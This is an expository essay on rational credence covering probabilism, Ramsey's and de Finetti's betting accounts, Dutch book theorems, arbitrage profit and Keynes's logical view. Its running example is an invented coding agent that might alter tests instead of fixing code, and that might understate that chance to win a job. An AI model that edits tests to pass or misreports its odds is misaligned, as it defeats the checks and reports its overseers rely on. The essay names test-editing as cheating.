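# Dutch Book Coherence and Logical Consistency as Standards for Rational Credence

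## Credences and the standards proposed for them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, ranging from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). For about a century, philosophers, statisticians and economists have disagreed over what makes credences rational. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that rational credences are those that do not expose a person to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The economist John Maynard Keynes held that probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, and that rational credences follow that relation. Others treat the laws of probability as consistency rules that govern partial belief much as ordinary logic governs full belief. Most people in all three camps accept probabilism, the thesis that rational credences obey the laws of probability, at least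 when credences have numerical values. They accept it for different reasons, so they may disagree about why a particular person's credences are wrong.

### Degrees of belief and the laws of probability

People mostly talk about belief as a yes-or-no matter. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, shows what this leaves out with the example of a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. If she reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she may still believe that fusion is viable, but her attitude ought to shift somewhat. Credences record both the difference between the two beliefs and this shift, which a list of her beliefs would omit. Her credence in the brakes is higher than her credence in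 fusion, and her credence in fusion drops, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.8, after she reads about the difficulties.

She has credences in propositions. A proposition is something true or false that a declarative sentence can express. A world here is one logically possible way for all the propositions under discussion to be true or false, and it need not cover any others. If the propositions are "it will rain" and "it will be windy", there are four worlds. If they are "it will rain" and "it will rain heavily", there are only three, because it cannot rain heavily without raining.

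Take an invented case. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, receives some faulty code and a set of tests that the repaired code should pass. Before it starts, its user asks how likely each of three outcomes is:

- Pass: the agent leaves the tests alone and its code passes them.
- Fail: the agent leaves the tests alone and its code does not pass them.
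- Edit: the agent alters the tests instead of relying on the code.

Exactly one of Pass, Fail and Edit must happen, so there are three worlds. Suppose the agent answers 0.6 for Pass, 0.2 for Fail and 0.2 for Edit.

Write c(A) for the credence in a proposition A. The laws of probability are then:

1. No credence is negative: c(A) ≥ 0.
2. Logical truths get certainty: if A is a logical truth, c(A) = 1.
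3. Exclusive alternatives add: if A and B cannot both be true, c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

How demanding the second law is depends on what counts as a logical truth, because a reasoner has to know more to comply with a broader version. Some versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, cover only the truths of propositional logic, such as "it will rain or it will not". Others cover every logical truth, or even every necessary truth, such as "nothing is both red and green all over".

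The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple recipe for obeying all three laws when there are finitely many worlds. Each world gets a non-negative number, the numbers sum to 1, and each proposition gets the total for the worlds in which it is true. The agent's answers follow this recipe, so its credence that it will leave the tests alone has to be 0.8, the sum of 0.6 for Pass and 0.2 for Fail.

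Two consequences of the laws come up constantly. First, c(A) + c(not A) = 1, because A and not A are exclusive and "A or not A" is a logical truth. Second, if A entails B, then c(A) cannot exceed c(B). B is true either together with A or without it, and these cases are exclusive, so c(B) equals c(A) plus the credence that B is true without A, which cannot be negative. Someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number therefore breaks the laws, however the die lands.

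The conditional probability of A given B is the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. It equals c(A and B) divided by c(B), provided that c(B) is above zero. Supposing that the agent leaves the tests alone, its credence in Pass is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. When a reasoner actually learns B, most Bayesians (the school that models rational belief with credences and the laws of probability) say she should update by conditionalization. She lowers her credence in the worlds that the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor. If the user locks the test files, Edit falls to 0, Pass rises to 0.75 and Fail rises to 0.25, so Pass remains three times as likely as Fail. The three laws alone don't require this update, because they govern credences held at one time. An agent could satisfy them on Monday and again on Tuesday with unrelated credences.

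### Consistency, and why it does not simply carry over

Full beliefs are consistent if there is a world in which they are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) opens with somebody who believes that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and also that she wrote fewer than four, which cannot both be true. It also describes somebody whose credence that Eliot wrote more than six novels is higher than her credence that Eliot wrote more than five. The two mistakes look similar, which may suggest that breaking the laws of probability is a graded form of inconsistency.

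Credences are not true or false in the way full beliefs are. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. If it rains, a full belief that it would stay dry turns out false, but the credence of 0.5 does not. Neither credence contradicts any fact about the weather. The test for full beliefs, whether they can all be true together, therefore does not apply. The two credences sum to 1.1, while the laws of probability require 1, but this does not show that they are irrational, because whether a rational person must obey those laws is the question in dispute.

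The likeness between coherence and consistency is loose in another respect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) objects that only the addition law relates one credence to another, while the law about logical truths constrains individual credences. This difference is small, since consistency also forbids a single belief that contradicts itself. The larger difference is that consistency never requires anyone to believe anything, so a person with no beliefs is consistent. The law about logical truths, by contrast, requires full certainty of any logical truth on which one has a credence. Its nearest counterpart for full beliefs is closure, the requirement to believe whatever one's beliefs jointly entail. Titelbaum finds both closure and consistency implausibly demanding in their plain form, since any set of beliefs has infinitely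 many consequences and an inconsistency may be too obscure for the believer to see.

Logical consistency is disputed even as a standard for full belief. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, a fair lottery has sold a million tickets. A ticket holder believes of each ticket that it will lose, and she also believes that some ticket will win. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Her credences, however, obey the laws of probability exactly if she gives 0.999999 to any given ticket losing and 1 to some ticket winning. Those laws therefore do not require the propositions a person is nearly sure of to be consistent with one another, so someone who believes whatever she is nearly sure of can have inconsistent beliefs even when her credences are flawless.

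De Finetti called credences coherent if they allow no Dutch book, a set of bets at the agent's own prices that together lose money in every world. For finitely many propositions, these are exactly the credences that obey the laws of probability, and "coherent" now commonly means obeying those laws. Ramsey called such credences "consistent". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he explained that credences that break the laws are "inconsistent in the sense that" they violate the laws of preference between options. The two beliefs about George Eliot are inconsistent in a different sense. Both men did regard incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, but this was a philosophical claim, and their choice of word does not prove it. "Consistent" is best kept for full beliefs and "coherent" for credences. Even then, some Bayesians want coherence to include more than the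 three laws, for example a ban on credences of exactly 0 or 1 in matters that logic leaves open.

### Four questions about a credence

Critics of a set of credences may object that the credences don't fit one another, don't fit the evidence, don't match frequencies, or aren't close to the truth. Writers often confuse these objections. The example of the coding agent helps distinguish them, because checking each one requires different information.

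Suppose the agent had answered 0.6 for Pass, 0.3 for Fail and 0.2 for Edit. These add up to 1.1, so the answers do not fit together. A critic can find this out by logic and addition, without running the code or looking up the agent's record, but does have to check that the question makes the three outcomes mutually exclusive. If "pass" had meant passing by any means, including altered tests, Pass and Edit could both have come true, and a total above 1 would not have been a fault.

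Now suppose the answers are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. They sum to 1 and are coherent. But the agent has a log of its last fifty tasks of this sort, and it altered the tests in ten of them. A credence of 0.01 in Edit does not fit that evidence. Showing this takes more than arithmetic, because it requires the log and some view of how strongly the log bears on the next task. Philosophers disagree about how exact such a view can be. According to the Uniqueness Thesis, any body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. Permissivists deny this, but they can still call 0.01 far too low without supposing that a single figure is right.

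An agent is calibrated when its stated credences match frequencies, so that claims given 70 per cent come true about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is normally a property of a record, and a single task gives almost no evidence of it. It also depends on which cases are counted as alike, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. On a Python task in a large codebase, the agent may put 0.6 on Pass because it passes 60 per cent of Python tasks, and 0.5 on "not Pass" because it fails half of its tasks in large codebases. Each credence matches a real frequency, but the two sum to 1.1. Philosophers who want to derive the laws of probability from calibration, such as Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony, therefore have to set conditions on which propositions count as similar.

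Accuracy, or closeness to the truth, is a separate standard. If a true proposition has the value 1 and a false one the value 0, a credence is more accurate the nearer it is to that value. Good calibration does not guarantee high accuracy. An agent that passes sixty of a hundred tasks and gives a credence of 0.6 to Pass every time is perfectly calibrated, but its credences are on average 0.48 from the truth, and it has used nothing it could learn about each particular task. A second agent also passes sixty, but it answers 0.9 on sixty of the tasks, of which it passes 54, and 0.15 on the other forty, of which it passes six. It is also perfectly calibrated, but because it can tell the easy tasks from the hard ones, its credences are on average only 0.21 from the truth.

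Accuracy in a single case can also be luck. An agent might give 0.99 to Pass on unfamiliar code with no grounds, while a careful agent gives 0.7. If Pass turns out to be true, the first agent was closer to the truth, but few people would call it more rational.

Some complaints about the agent fall under none of the four standards. Someone who says that altering tests is cheating is criticizing the act, and a credence of 0.9 in Edit might still be coherent, well supported, calibrated and accurate. A user may also suspect that the agent answers 0 for Edit because that answer gets it the job. Titelbaum distinguishes practical rationality, which concerns the connection between an attitude and action, from theoretical rationality, which assesses the attitude as a representation of the world. Pascal's wager is the standard illustration, since belief in God may be worth having for its rewards even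 if the evidence points the other way. Likewise, an answer of 0 may win the agent the job and still be a bad estimate. It may not even express a credence, if nothing else the agent does fits with it.

### Where each position begins

The betting position's basic standard is that an agent's credences fit together. The test uses only the agent's own betting prices, so applying it requires no judgment about the evidence and no record of results. Evidence comes in later, through the rule for changing credences, and subjective Bayesians accept that two people who start from different coherent credences may both be rational.

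Keynes starts from how well credences fit the evidence. If logic fixes how far the evidence supports each conclusion, and if those degrees of support obey the laws of probability, then credences that match them will also be coherent. His position depends on the claim that such degrees of support exist and that people can recognise them.

Those who see the laws of probability as rules of consistency for partial belief are, like Ramsey and de Finetti, concerned with how credences fit together, but they want to locate the fault in the credences themselves rather than in the results of betting. Some appeal to accuracy, arguing that incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. None of the three positions treats frequencies as basic, even though a calibration record is often the easiest thing to collect.

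The three would mostly agree about the agent that answered 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A follower of Ramsey or de Finetti would say that a bettor could exploit the answers, a follower of Keynes that at least one of them must depart from what the evidence supports, and a defender of the consistency view that they conflict with each other whether or not anyone ever bets. They would disagree about the agent that answered 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 with the log in front of it. Keynes's view provides an objection to those answers, but coherence alone does not, so anyone who rests rationality on coherence must either find a further norm that the answers break or accept them as rational.

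## Ramsey and de Finetti: credences that no set of bets can exploit

The betting account of credence has two founders, who worked independently. Ramsey (1926) set out what he called the logic of partial belief in *Truth and Probability*. He read much of the paper to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge, but it was not published until 1931, the year after he died at the age of 26. In Italy, Bruno de Finetti had written a complete exposition of his own version by April 1928 and published first, in 1930, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*. His best-known statement is *La prévision* (1937), or "Foresight", which grew out of lectures he gave in Paris in 1935, according to Galavotti in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey*. De Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after *La prévision* was published. Armendt (2003), in *Frank Plumpton Ramsey*, notes that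 Ramsey's paper was not widely appreciated before the work of the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954.

### Belief as readiness to act

Someone told to believe a proposition to degree two-thirds can't do so unless she knows what such a belief would be. Ramsey therefore starts with measurement. He rejects the idea that a strong belief is one with a strong feeling of conviction, because people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. Feelings also come in units of just noticeable difference, and he sees no reason why these should match the scale of probabilities. He instead takes the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it.

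A belief is strong if it would guide action in suitable circumstances, even if the person never acts on it, just as arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody does. We can also measure a belief's strength without knowing what goes on inside the believer. Physicists measured electric current by how far it deflected a needle when they could only guess what the current was.

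Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one of two roads is the right one. He sets off along it and then sees somebody across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the less far he will go out of his way. Let r be the value to him of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, f(x) the cost of walking x yards to ask, and p his credence that he is on the right road. If he doesn't ask, he can expect p × r + (1 − p) × w. If he asks, and the stranger knows the way, he gets r − f(x). Asking therefore pays as long as f(x) is less than (r − w)(1 − p). At d, the greatest distance he would go, the two are equal, so

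p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w).

If he values reaching the right place at 10 and the wrong place at 2, and the longest walk he would make has a disutility of 2, his credence is 1 − 2/(10 − 2), or 0.75.

The calculation assumes that he goes by mathematical expectation, meaning he multiplies the value of each outcome by his credence in it and adds the results. It also assumes that somebody already knows what the outcomes are worth to him. Ramsey devotes most of his construction to trying to justify the second assumption.

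### From preferences to credences

The old way to measure a belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will take. Ramsey thinks this method is fundamentally sound but inexact and not general enough. It is inexact partly because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many, and partly because some people enjoy the excitement of betting and others hate it. Offering the bet may also change the person's opinion.

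An invented case shows roughly how large the first problem is. A woman owns £100, and every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. Her credence that a coin will land heads is one half. She would pay at most £38.20 for a bet that pays £100 on heads, but she would not sell the same bet for less than £61.80, so she has no fair price for it. If the bet pays only £1, the two figures are £0.499 and £0.501, and the gap almost disappears. Smaller stakes therefore help, but Ramsey objects that people can't be bothered with trifles, which makes the measurement unreliable for a different reason.

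Ramsey proposes to replace money with value as the person's own preferences reveal it. He relies on a simple psychological theory that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He concedes that psychologists had given up this theory, but compares it with Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although known to be false.

An observer can infer a person's credences from her choices only by knowing how much she values the outcomes, but inferring those values from her choices between gambles requires knowing her credences. Ramsey avoids this circularity by using what he calls an ethically neutral proposition. A proposition is ethically neutral for her if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true always have the same value for her. The proposition that a coin lands heads usually qualifies, but the proposition that her own team wins a match does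 not, because she would want the team to win even if nobody had bet.

Let p be such a proposition, and let α and β be two outcomes of which she prefers α. Offer her these options:

- α if p is true, β if it is false
- β if p is true, α if it is false

If she has no preference between them, her credence in p is one half, because she would prefer the first option if she were more confident in p and the second if she were less confident. This test does not require assigning numerical values to α and β.

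Once she has a proposition of this kind, we can place her values on a scale. If she is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not", then α + δ = β + γ, because each outcome has weight one half, and so α − β = γ − δ. Ramsey lists axioms under which such comparisons match values one-to-one with the real numbers. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Suppose a person assigns a value of 0 to staying at home and 1 to a week in Rome. If she is indifferent between a weekend in York and a fair coin toss between Rome and home, York is worth 0.5 to her. If she is also indifferent between a weekend in Paris and a fair coin toss between Rome and York, Paris is worth 0.75. An observer can keep halving intervals in this way to measure the values she assigns to outcomes as finely as he likes.

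These values determine her credences in other propositions. If she is indifferent between an outcome of value α for certain and a gamble that gives one of value β if a proposition is true and one of value γ if it is false, her credence in the proposition is (α − γ) / (β − γ). Suppose Paris has value 0.75, Rome 1 and home 0, and she is indifferent between Paris for certain and a gamble that gives Rome if it rains tomorrow and home if it does not. Her credence in rain is then (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 0.75. Rain need not be ethically neutral, as long as "Rome" stands for the whole outcome, including the rain.

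Ramsey derives the laws of probability from these definitions and axioms. In the simplest case, the gamble that gives (α − γ) / (β − γ) as her credence in a proposition also gives (β − α) / (β − γ) as her credence in its negation, and the two sum to 1.

The proof doesn't need a bookmaker. Ramsey's first objection to someone whose credences break the laws of probability is that her choices would depend on the exact form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". For example, someone might have credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not. To her, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.6. A package of 1 for certain and a debt of 1 that falls due if it stays dry would leave her with the same amount as the ticket, whether or not it rains. But she prices the debt at 0.5, so she values the package at only 0.5.

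Ramsey adds only afterwards that such a person "could have a book made against him by a cunning better" and would lose in any event. He returns to the point briefly on the next page and says no more about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the brevity of the remark led to much confusion later about what he meant to prove by it.

### De Finetti's fair price

De Finetti more directly identified a person's credence with the price at which that person would bet, and in his early papers he kept the stakes in money. Gillies presents the procedure as an experiment. A psychologist asks Mr B to name a price q for a bet on some event, and she chooses the stake S only after he has named it. Mr B pays her q × S and gets S back if the event happens. S can be negative, which makes Mr B the seller.

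Mr B must name his price before he knows whether he will buy or sell, because he would name a low price if he knew he was buying and a high one if he knew he was selling. Gillies compares him to a share dealer whom a customer asks for the value of a share without saying whether she wants to buy or sell. The dealer can't safely overstate or understate the value, so he does best to state what he thinks the share is worth. Real dealers avoid the problem by quoting two prices, which de Finetti's definition does not allow.

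On this account, we should speak only of a particular person's probability of rain, not of *the* probability of rain. De Finetti required only that a person's prices be coherent, so two people with the same evidence and different prices may both be reasonable. Ramsey similarly says that formal logic allows a man's initial expectation of drawing a white ball from an urn to be "any he likes" if it is consistent with his other expectations. But Ramsey also wanted what Armendt describes as a broader human logic, the logic of truth, to determine which opinions would be reasonable. De Finetti instead used a symmetry between cases, now known as exchangeability, to explain why people who see the same evidence so often end up agreeing.

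They also disagreed over whether the bets should be in money. De Finetti needed stakes small enough, relative to a person's wealth, for money to stand in for utility. Gillies sides with de Finetti, because a psychologist can bet a pound with Mr B on tomorrow's rain but can't offer him a choice between whole courses of the world. He places that part of Ramsey's method in "the realm of pure fantasy". To the objection that people won't take small bets seriously, Gillies replies that the stake can be harmless to Mr B's finances but large enough to make him think. De Finetti had his students name prices on Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who nearly always did best.

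Betting with money is practical, but Ramsey's method has its own advantage. A Dutch book combines several bets, so if they are in money, their total must stay small, and even then the result is only approximate. Ramsey offers one gamble at a time, over outcomes whose values he has already fixed, so he never adds up winnings from separate bets. His method requires the very strong assumption that, for every proposition and every level of value, there are two possible worlds with that value, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false.

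Neither Ramsey nor de Finetti thought that people have exact numerical degrees of belief. Ramsey compared the degree of a belief to a time interval in Einstein's physics, which has no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. De Finetti, as quoted by Gillies, called precise values a fiction, but a fruitful one as long as people remember that the results will be no more precise than the inputs.

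### The Dutch book theorem, one law at a time

Suppose that an agent will buy or sell any number of bets on a proposition A at a price equal to the agent's credence in A, c(A), where each bet pays 1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. The buyer of one bet gains 1 − c(A) if A is true and loses c(A) if it is false, and the seller's results are the reverse. The Dutch book theorem states that if the agent's credences break the laws of probability, some set of these bets loses the agent money in every world. A bettor can find that set using only the agent's prices and some logic, without knowing anything about the subject of the bets.

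**Coherent credences lie between 0 and 1.** Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. An agent whose credence in rain is −0.1 will sell this bet for −0.1, which means paying someone 0.1 to take it. The agent then loses 0.1 if the day is dry and 1.1 if it rains. A credence above 1 also guarantees a loss. An agent whose credence is 1.2 will buy the bet for 1.2, and loses 0.2 if it rains and 1.2 if it does not.

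**Logical truths get credence 1.** Suppose the agent gives credence 0.9 to "it will rain or it will not". The bettor buys a bet on this from the agent for 0.9 and collects 1 whatever happens, so the agent loses 0.1.

**Exclusive alternatives add.** Go back to the coding agent with credences of 0.6 in Pass, 0.2 in Fail and 0.2 in Edit. Its credence that it will leave the tests alone, which is to say in "Pass or Fail", should be 0.8. Suppose it says 0.7. The bettor sells it a bet on Pass and a bet on Fail, and buys from it a bet on "Pass or Fail". The agent's results are these:

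| World | Buys Pass at 0.6 | Buys Fail at 0.2 | Sells "Pass or Fail" at 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Fail | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Edit | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The agent has paid 0.8 for two bets that together pay the same as the third, which it has sold for 0.7, so it loses 0.1. If it had priced the third bet at 0.9, the bettor would have taken the other side of all three bets, and the agent would again have lost 0.1. The loss in both cases equals the difference between the third bet's price and the combined price of the other two.

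As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the agent considers each bet in such a book fair because its expected value at the agent's credences is zero. The loss comes from combining the bets. The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* makes explicit the assumption behind this step, that an agent who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. Critics don't dispute the theorem, but they have attacked this assumption and questioned whether a guaranteed loss reveals a fault in the beliefs or only in the betting.

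In the third case the bettor relied on the agent having a price for "Pass or Fail", but people often have no price for the compound. A forecaster might give only three credences: 0.7 to rain, 0.7 to wind and 0.3 to both together. These figures don't directly violate any of the three laws, but no coherent set of credences contains them, since the credence in "rain or wind" would have to be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3, or 1.1. A bettor can exploit her even if she never states that credence. She buys the bets on rain and on wind for 1.4 and sells the joint bet for 0.3, so she pays 1.1 overall. If just one of the two happens, she collects 1. If both happen, she collects 2 and pays out 1. If neither happens, she collects nothing. She therefore loses at least 0.1 in every world.

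The general theorem covers cases like hers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives a version for a finite list of events, in which prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they agree with some probability measure over all the combinations of those events.

### Bets that are called off

Conditional credences also correspond to betting prices. A conditional bet on A given B costs r and pays 1 if A and B are both true and nothing if B is true and A is false. If B is false, the bet is called off and the buyer gets r back. Ramsey remarks that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century, and he defines "the degree of belief in p given q" by the odds at which a person would now make one.

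The law for conditional credences says that c(A and B) = r × c(B), so the coding agent should price a bet on Pass, given that it leaves the tests alone, at 0.75. Suppose it says 0.9. The bettor then makes three trades:

- He sells the agent the conditional bet for 0.9.
- He buys from the agent a bet on Pass for 0.6.
- He sells the agent nine-tenths of a bet on "the tests stay as they are", for 0.72.

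The agent loses 0.12 overall in each of the three possible cases. If the code passes, the agent gains 0.1 on the conditional bet, loses 0.4 on the second trade and gains 0.18 on the third. If the code fails, the agent loses 0.9 on the conditional bet, gains 0.6 on the second trade and gains 0.18 on the third. If the agent alters the tests, the conditional bet is called off, and the agent gains 0.6 on the second trade and loses 0.72 on the third.

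The recipe works because a conditional bet has the same net results as a bundle of ordinary bets. Somebody who buys a bet on "A and B" and sells r bets on B receives 1 − r if both are true, owes r if only B is true, and receives and owes nothing if B is false. The bundle costs c(A and B) − r × c(B) at the outset, while the conditional bet has no such extra cost. Unless that difference is zero, a bettor can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the more expensive one.

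All these prices hold at one time. Ramsey notes that the price of a conditional bet on p given q is not the credence a person would have in p if she came to know q, because learning q might, for psychological reasons, upset her whole system of beliefs. A further argument, due to David Lewis, extends the method to plans for changing one's mind. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves the result in general, and the coding agent provides an example. Suppose its current credences are coherent, so that its price for a bet on Pass given unaltered tests is 0.75, but it plans to move to 0.9 if it learns that the tests are unaltered. A bettor who knows the plan buys the conditional bet from the agent now at 0.75. He also sells the agent 0.15 of a bet that the tests are unaltered, for 0.12. If they are unaltered, he then sells the agent a bet on Pass at its new price of 0.9.

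If the tests are unaltered, the payoffs of the two bets on Pass cancel, but the agent sold one bet for 0.75 and bought the other for 0.90, so it loses 0.15 on them and gains 0.03 on the side bet. If the tests are altered, the conditional bet is called off and the agent loses 0.12 on the side bet. Either way the agent loses 0.12 overall, although its prices were coherent on each day. Planning to update by conditionalization prevents this sure loss.

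### Why coherent credences are safe

The Dutch book theorem would not support the laws of probability if people who obeyed them could be exploited too. The argument therefore also depends on the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955: if credences obey the laws, no set of bets at the prices they set loses money in every world.

The proof uses the fact that coherent credences over finitely many worlds come from non-negative weights that sum to 1. For any single bet at the agent's own price, the weighted average of the results across worlds is zero. For example, the coding agent that buys a bet on Pass at 0.6 gains 0.4 in a world with weight 0.6 and loses 0.6 in two worlds with weights of 0.2 each, so the average is 0.24 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. Conditional bets at the right price also average zero, and so does any finite collection of these bets, because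 its average is the sum of theirs. If a collection lost money in every world, its weighted average would be negative, so no finite collection of these bets can guarantee a loss.

The converse is limited to finitely many bets, since infinite collections raise separate questions about which form of the addition law to adopt. It is also limited to bets priced at the same time, so Lewis's bettor, who needs prices from two different days, is not a counterexample.

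The definition of a guaranteed loss also needs care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the laws of probability require certainty only in the truths of propositional logic, a person can obey them and still lose for sure by betting against "if b has F, then something has F". The remedy is to count as worlds only what is logically possible in the full sense, and to require certainty in whatever holds in all of them. Coherence does not protect an agent from better-informed bettors. Someone who has already seen the code pass can take money from an agent that prices Pass at 0.6, but that loss is not guaranteed in this sense, because the agent would have won in another world.

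Coherence also doesn't protect against every foolish bet. An agent that puts 0 on Edit will sell a bet on Edit for nothing. It can never gain from the sale, and it loses 1 if it alters the tests. This isn't a Dutch book, because the agent breaks even in the other worlds. Credences of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 obey all three laws. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states its converse too strongly, since its version would also exclude such bets. Some Bayesians favour an extra ban on credences of exactly 0 or 1, which would rule out these bets.

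### How incoherent: arbitrage profit as a distance

Some credences that allow a Dutch book are further from coherence than others. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will pay 1.10 for two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay 1 if they win. Exactly one will win, so she loses 0.10. The size of the loss doesn't measure her incoherence by itself, because a bettor who sells her a hundred times as many bets wins a hundred times as much. Dividing the loss by the total stake, which is the sum of what the bets would pay if each of them won, corrects for this. Here the total stake is 2, so she loses 0.05 per unit staked.

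The arbitrage profit is the largest profit per unit of total stake that a bettor can guarantee. Andrews proposes it as a check on the answers of language models and computes it with a linear program, which maximizes the bettor's profit in the world where he does worst, using stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1. The arbitrage profit is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

The arbitrage profit, 0.05, is also the smallest amount by which at least one credence must change to make the pair coherent. The person's 0.6 and 0.5 must fall by a total of 0.10, so at least one must fall by 0.05 or more. Lowering each by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45, and any other coherent pair requires a larger change to one of the credences. For instance, keeping 0.6 and cutting 0.5 to 0.4 changes one credence by 0.10.

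This holds for any finite list of propositions. Write c₁, …, cₙ for the stated credences, and let the bettor buy bᵢ bets on the i-th proposition, with a negative bᵢ for a sale. Pick any coherent credences p₁, …, pₙ, and average the bettor's profit over the worlds, using the weights behind those coherent credences. The average is

b₁(p₁ − c₁) + … + bₙ(pₙ − cₙ).

With a total stake of at most 1, this average profit can't exceed the largest gap between a pᵢ and its cᵢ. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit. So the arbitrage profit is never larger than the largest change a repair requires, even when the repair is chosen to make that change as small as possible.

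We can show that the bettor can get that much by considering a game in which the bettor chooses stakes, an opponent chooses coherent credences, and the bettor receives the average profit in the formula. If the bettor moves first, the opponent puts all the weight on the bettor's worst world, and the bettor gets the arbitrage profit. If the opponent moves first, the opponent chooses the credences that make the largest gap as small as possible, because the bettor will put his whole stake on the proposition with the largest gap. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the order of play does not affect the result in a game of this form, so the arbitrage profit equals the smallest value the opponent can give the largest gap.

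The theorem also has a geometric proof. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* treats a list of credences as a point in space and each world as a corner, with coordinate 1 for every true proposition and 0 for every false one. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of the corners. For rain and no rain, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45). The arrow from the nearest point to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.05, 0.05), which gives the stakes of a Dutch book with equal amounts on rain and on no rain. The same construction works for any point that is not a weighted average of the corners, so it proves the theorem even when the agent has no credence in many compound propositions.

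An agent's arbitrage profit depends on which propositions she has priced. The forecaster with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 has an arbitrage profit of one-thirtieth, because a loss of at least 0.1 is spread over three unit bets. If nobody had asked her about rain and wind together, her arbitrage profit would have been zero. Pricing more propositions can raise the profit but never lower it, since the bettor can ignore the new bets. It also makes the profit harder to compute. The program runs quickly relative to the number of worlds, but thirty logically independent propositions yield over a billion worlds.

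The distance from coherence measures how little a set of credences would have to change to fit together. It doesn't measure how far they are from the right answer or identify which of them was wrong. If the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has good evidence that it will stay dry, moving to 0.55 and 0.45 makes her unexploitable but leaves her far too confident of rain. Similarly, the coding agent that answered 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 has an arbitrage profit of zero, even though its answer conflicts with the evidence in its own log.

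## Keynes: probability as a logical relation between evidence and conclusion

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, argues that logic fixes how far evidence supports a conclusion, and that a rational credence must match that degree of support. This gives a reason to reject the coding agent's credence of 0.01 that it altered the tests, even though that credence is coherent, if it doesn't match the support the log provides. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, credits Keynes with the first clear and systematic case for this view, though a few philosophers had suggested similar ideas earlier. The book began as a fellowship dissertation, and the First World War delayed its publication. Broad (1922), in *Critical Notices*, recalled going over the proofs with Keynes and Bertrand Russell in the summer of 1914, before Keynes left for London to advise on the foreign exchanges.

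### A relation between propositions

Let h be a set of premises and a a conclusion. If knowing h justifies believing a to degree α, then Keynes says that a probability relation of degree α holds between them, and he writes a/h = α. The relation is certainty when h entails a, impossibility when h rules a out, and partial support in every other case. Keynes doesn't think anyone can define this relation in simpler terms, and he admits that he can't prove it exists. Instead, he appeals to ordinary argument, in which people who say that Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection mean more than that they feel inclined to agree with him.

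On this view, a proposition is probable only relative to evidence, just as a town is distant only relative to some other place. In Broad's example, a man who has just swallowed arsenic will, on that evidence, very probably be dead within half an hour. On the evidence that he swallowed arsenic and then an emetic, his death is much less probable. Both statements are correct. Probable arguments differ from deductive ones in this respect, because adding a premise never undoes an entailment. Broad adds that someone who has deduced a conclusion from true premises can assert it and forget the premises, whereas a probability always remains relative to its evidence.

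A person's evidence depends on her history, but Keynes denies that her opinion affects how strongly that evidence supports a conclusion.

Keynes calls a proposition such as "it will rain" primary. A secondary proposition states that a primary one stands in a particular probability relation to some body of evidence. To have a rational credence of α in rain, a person must know both her evidence and the secondary proposition that this evidence supports rain to degree α. Her credence falls short of certainty, but it rests on things she knows. Whether it is rational therefore depends on whether she is right about the support, not on whether it rains.

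She can work out some secondary propositions from others, but not the first ones in the chain, and for those Keynes relies on direct insight. People can see that a conclusion follows from a premise, and he thinks it a small step to say that they can sometimes see that it partly follows. Formal rules reduce the insight needed. He compares them to trigonometry, which lets a surveyor use objects he sees well to locate one he can hardly make out. He thinks that in most cases people need insight only to judge whether a new piece of evidence supports or counts against a conclusion.

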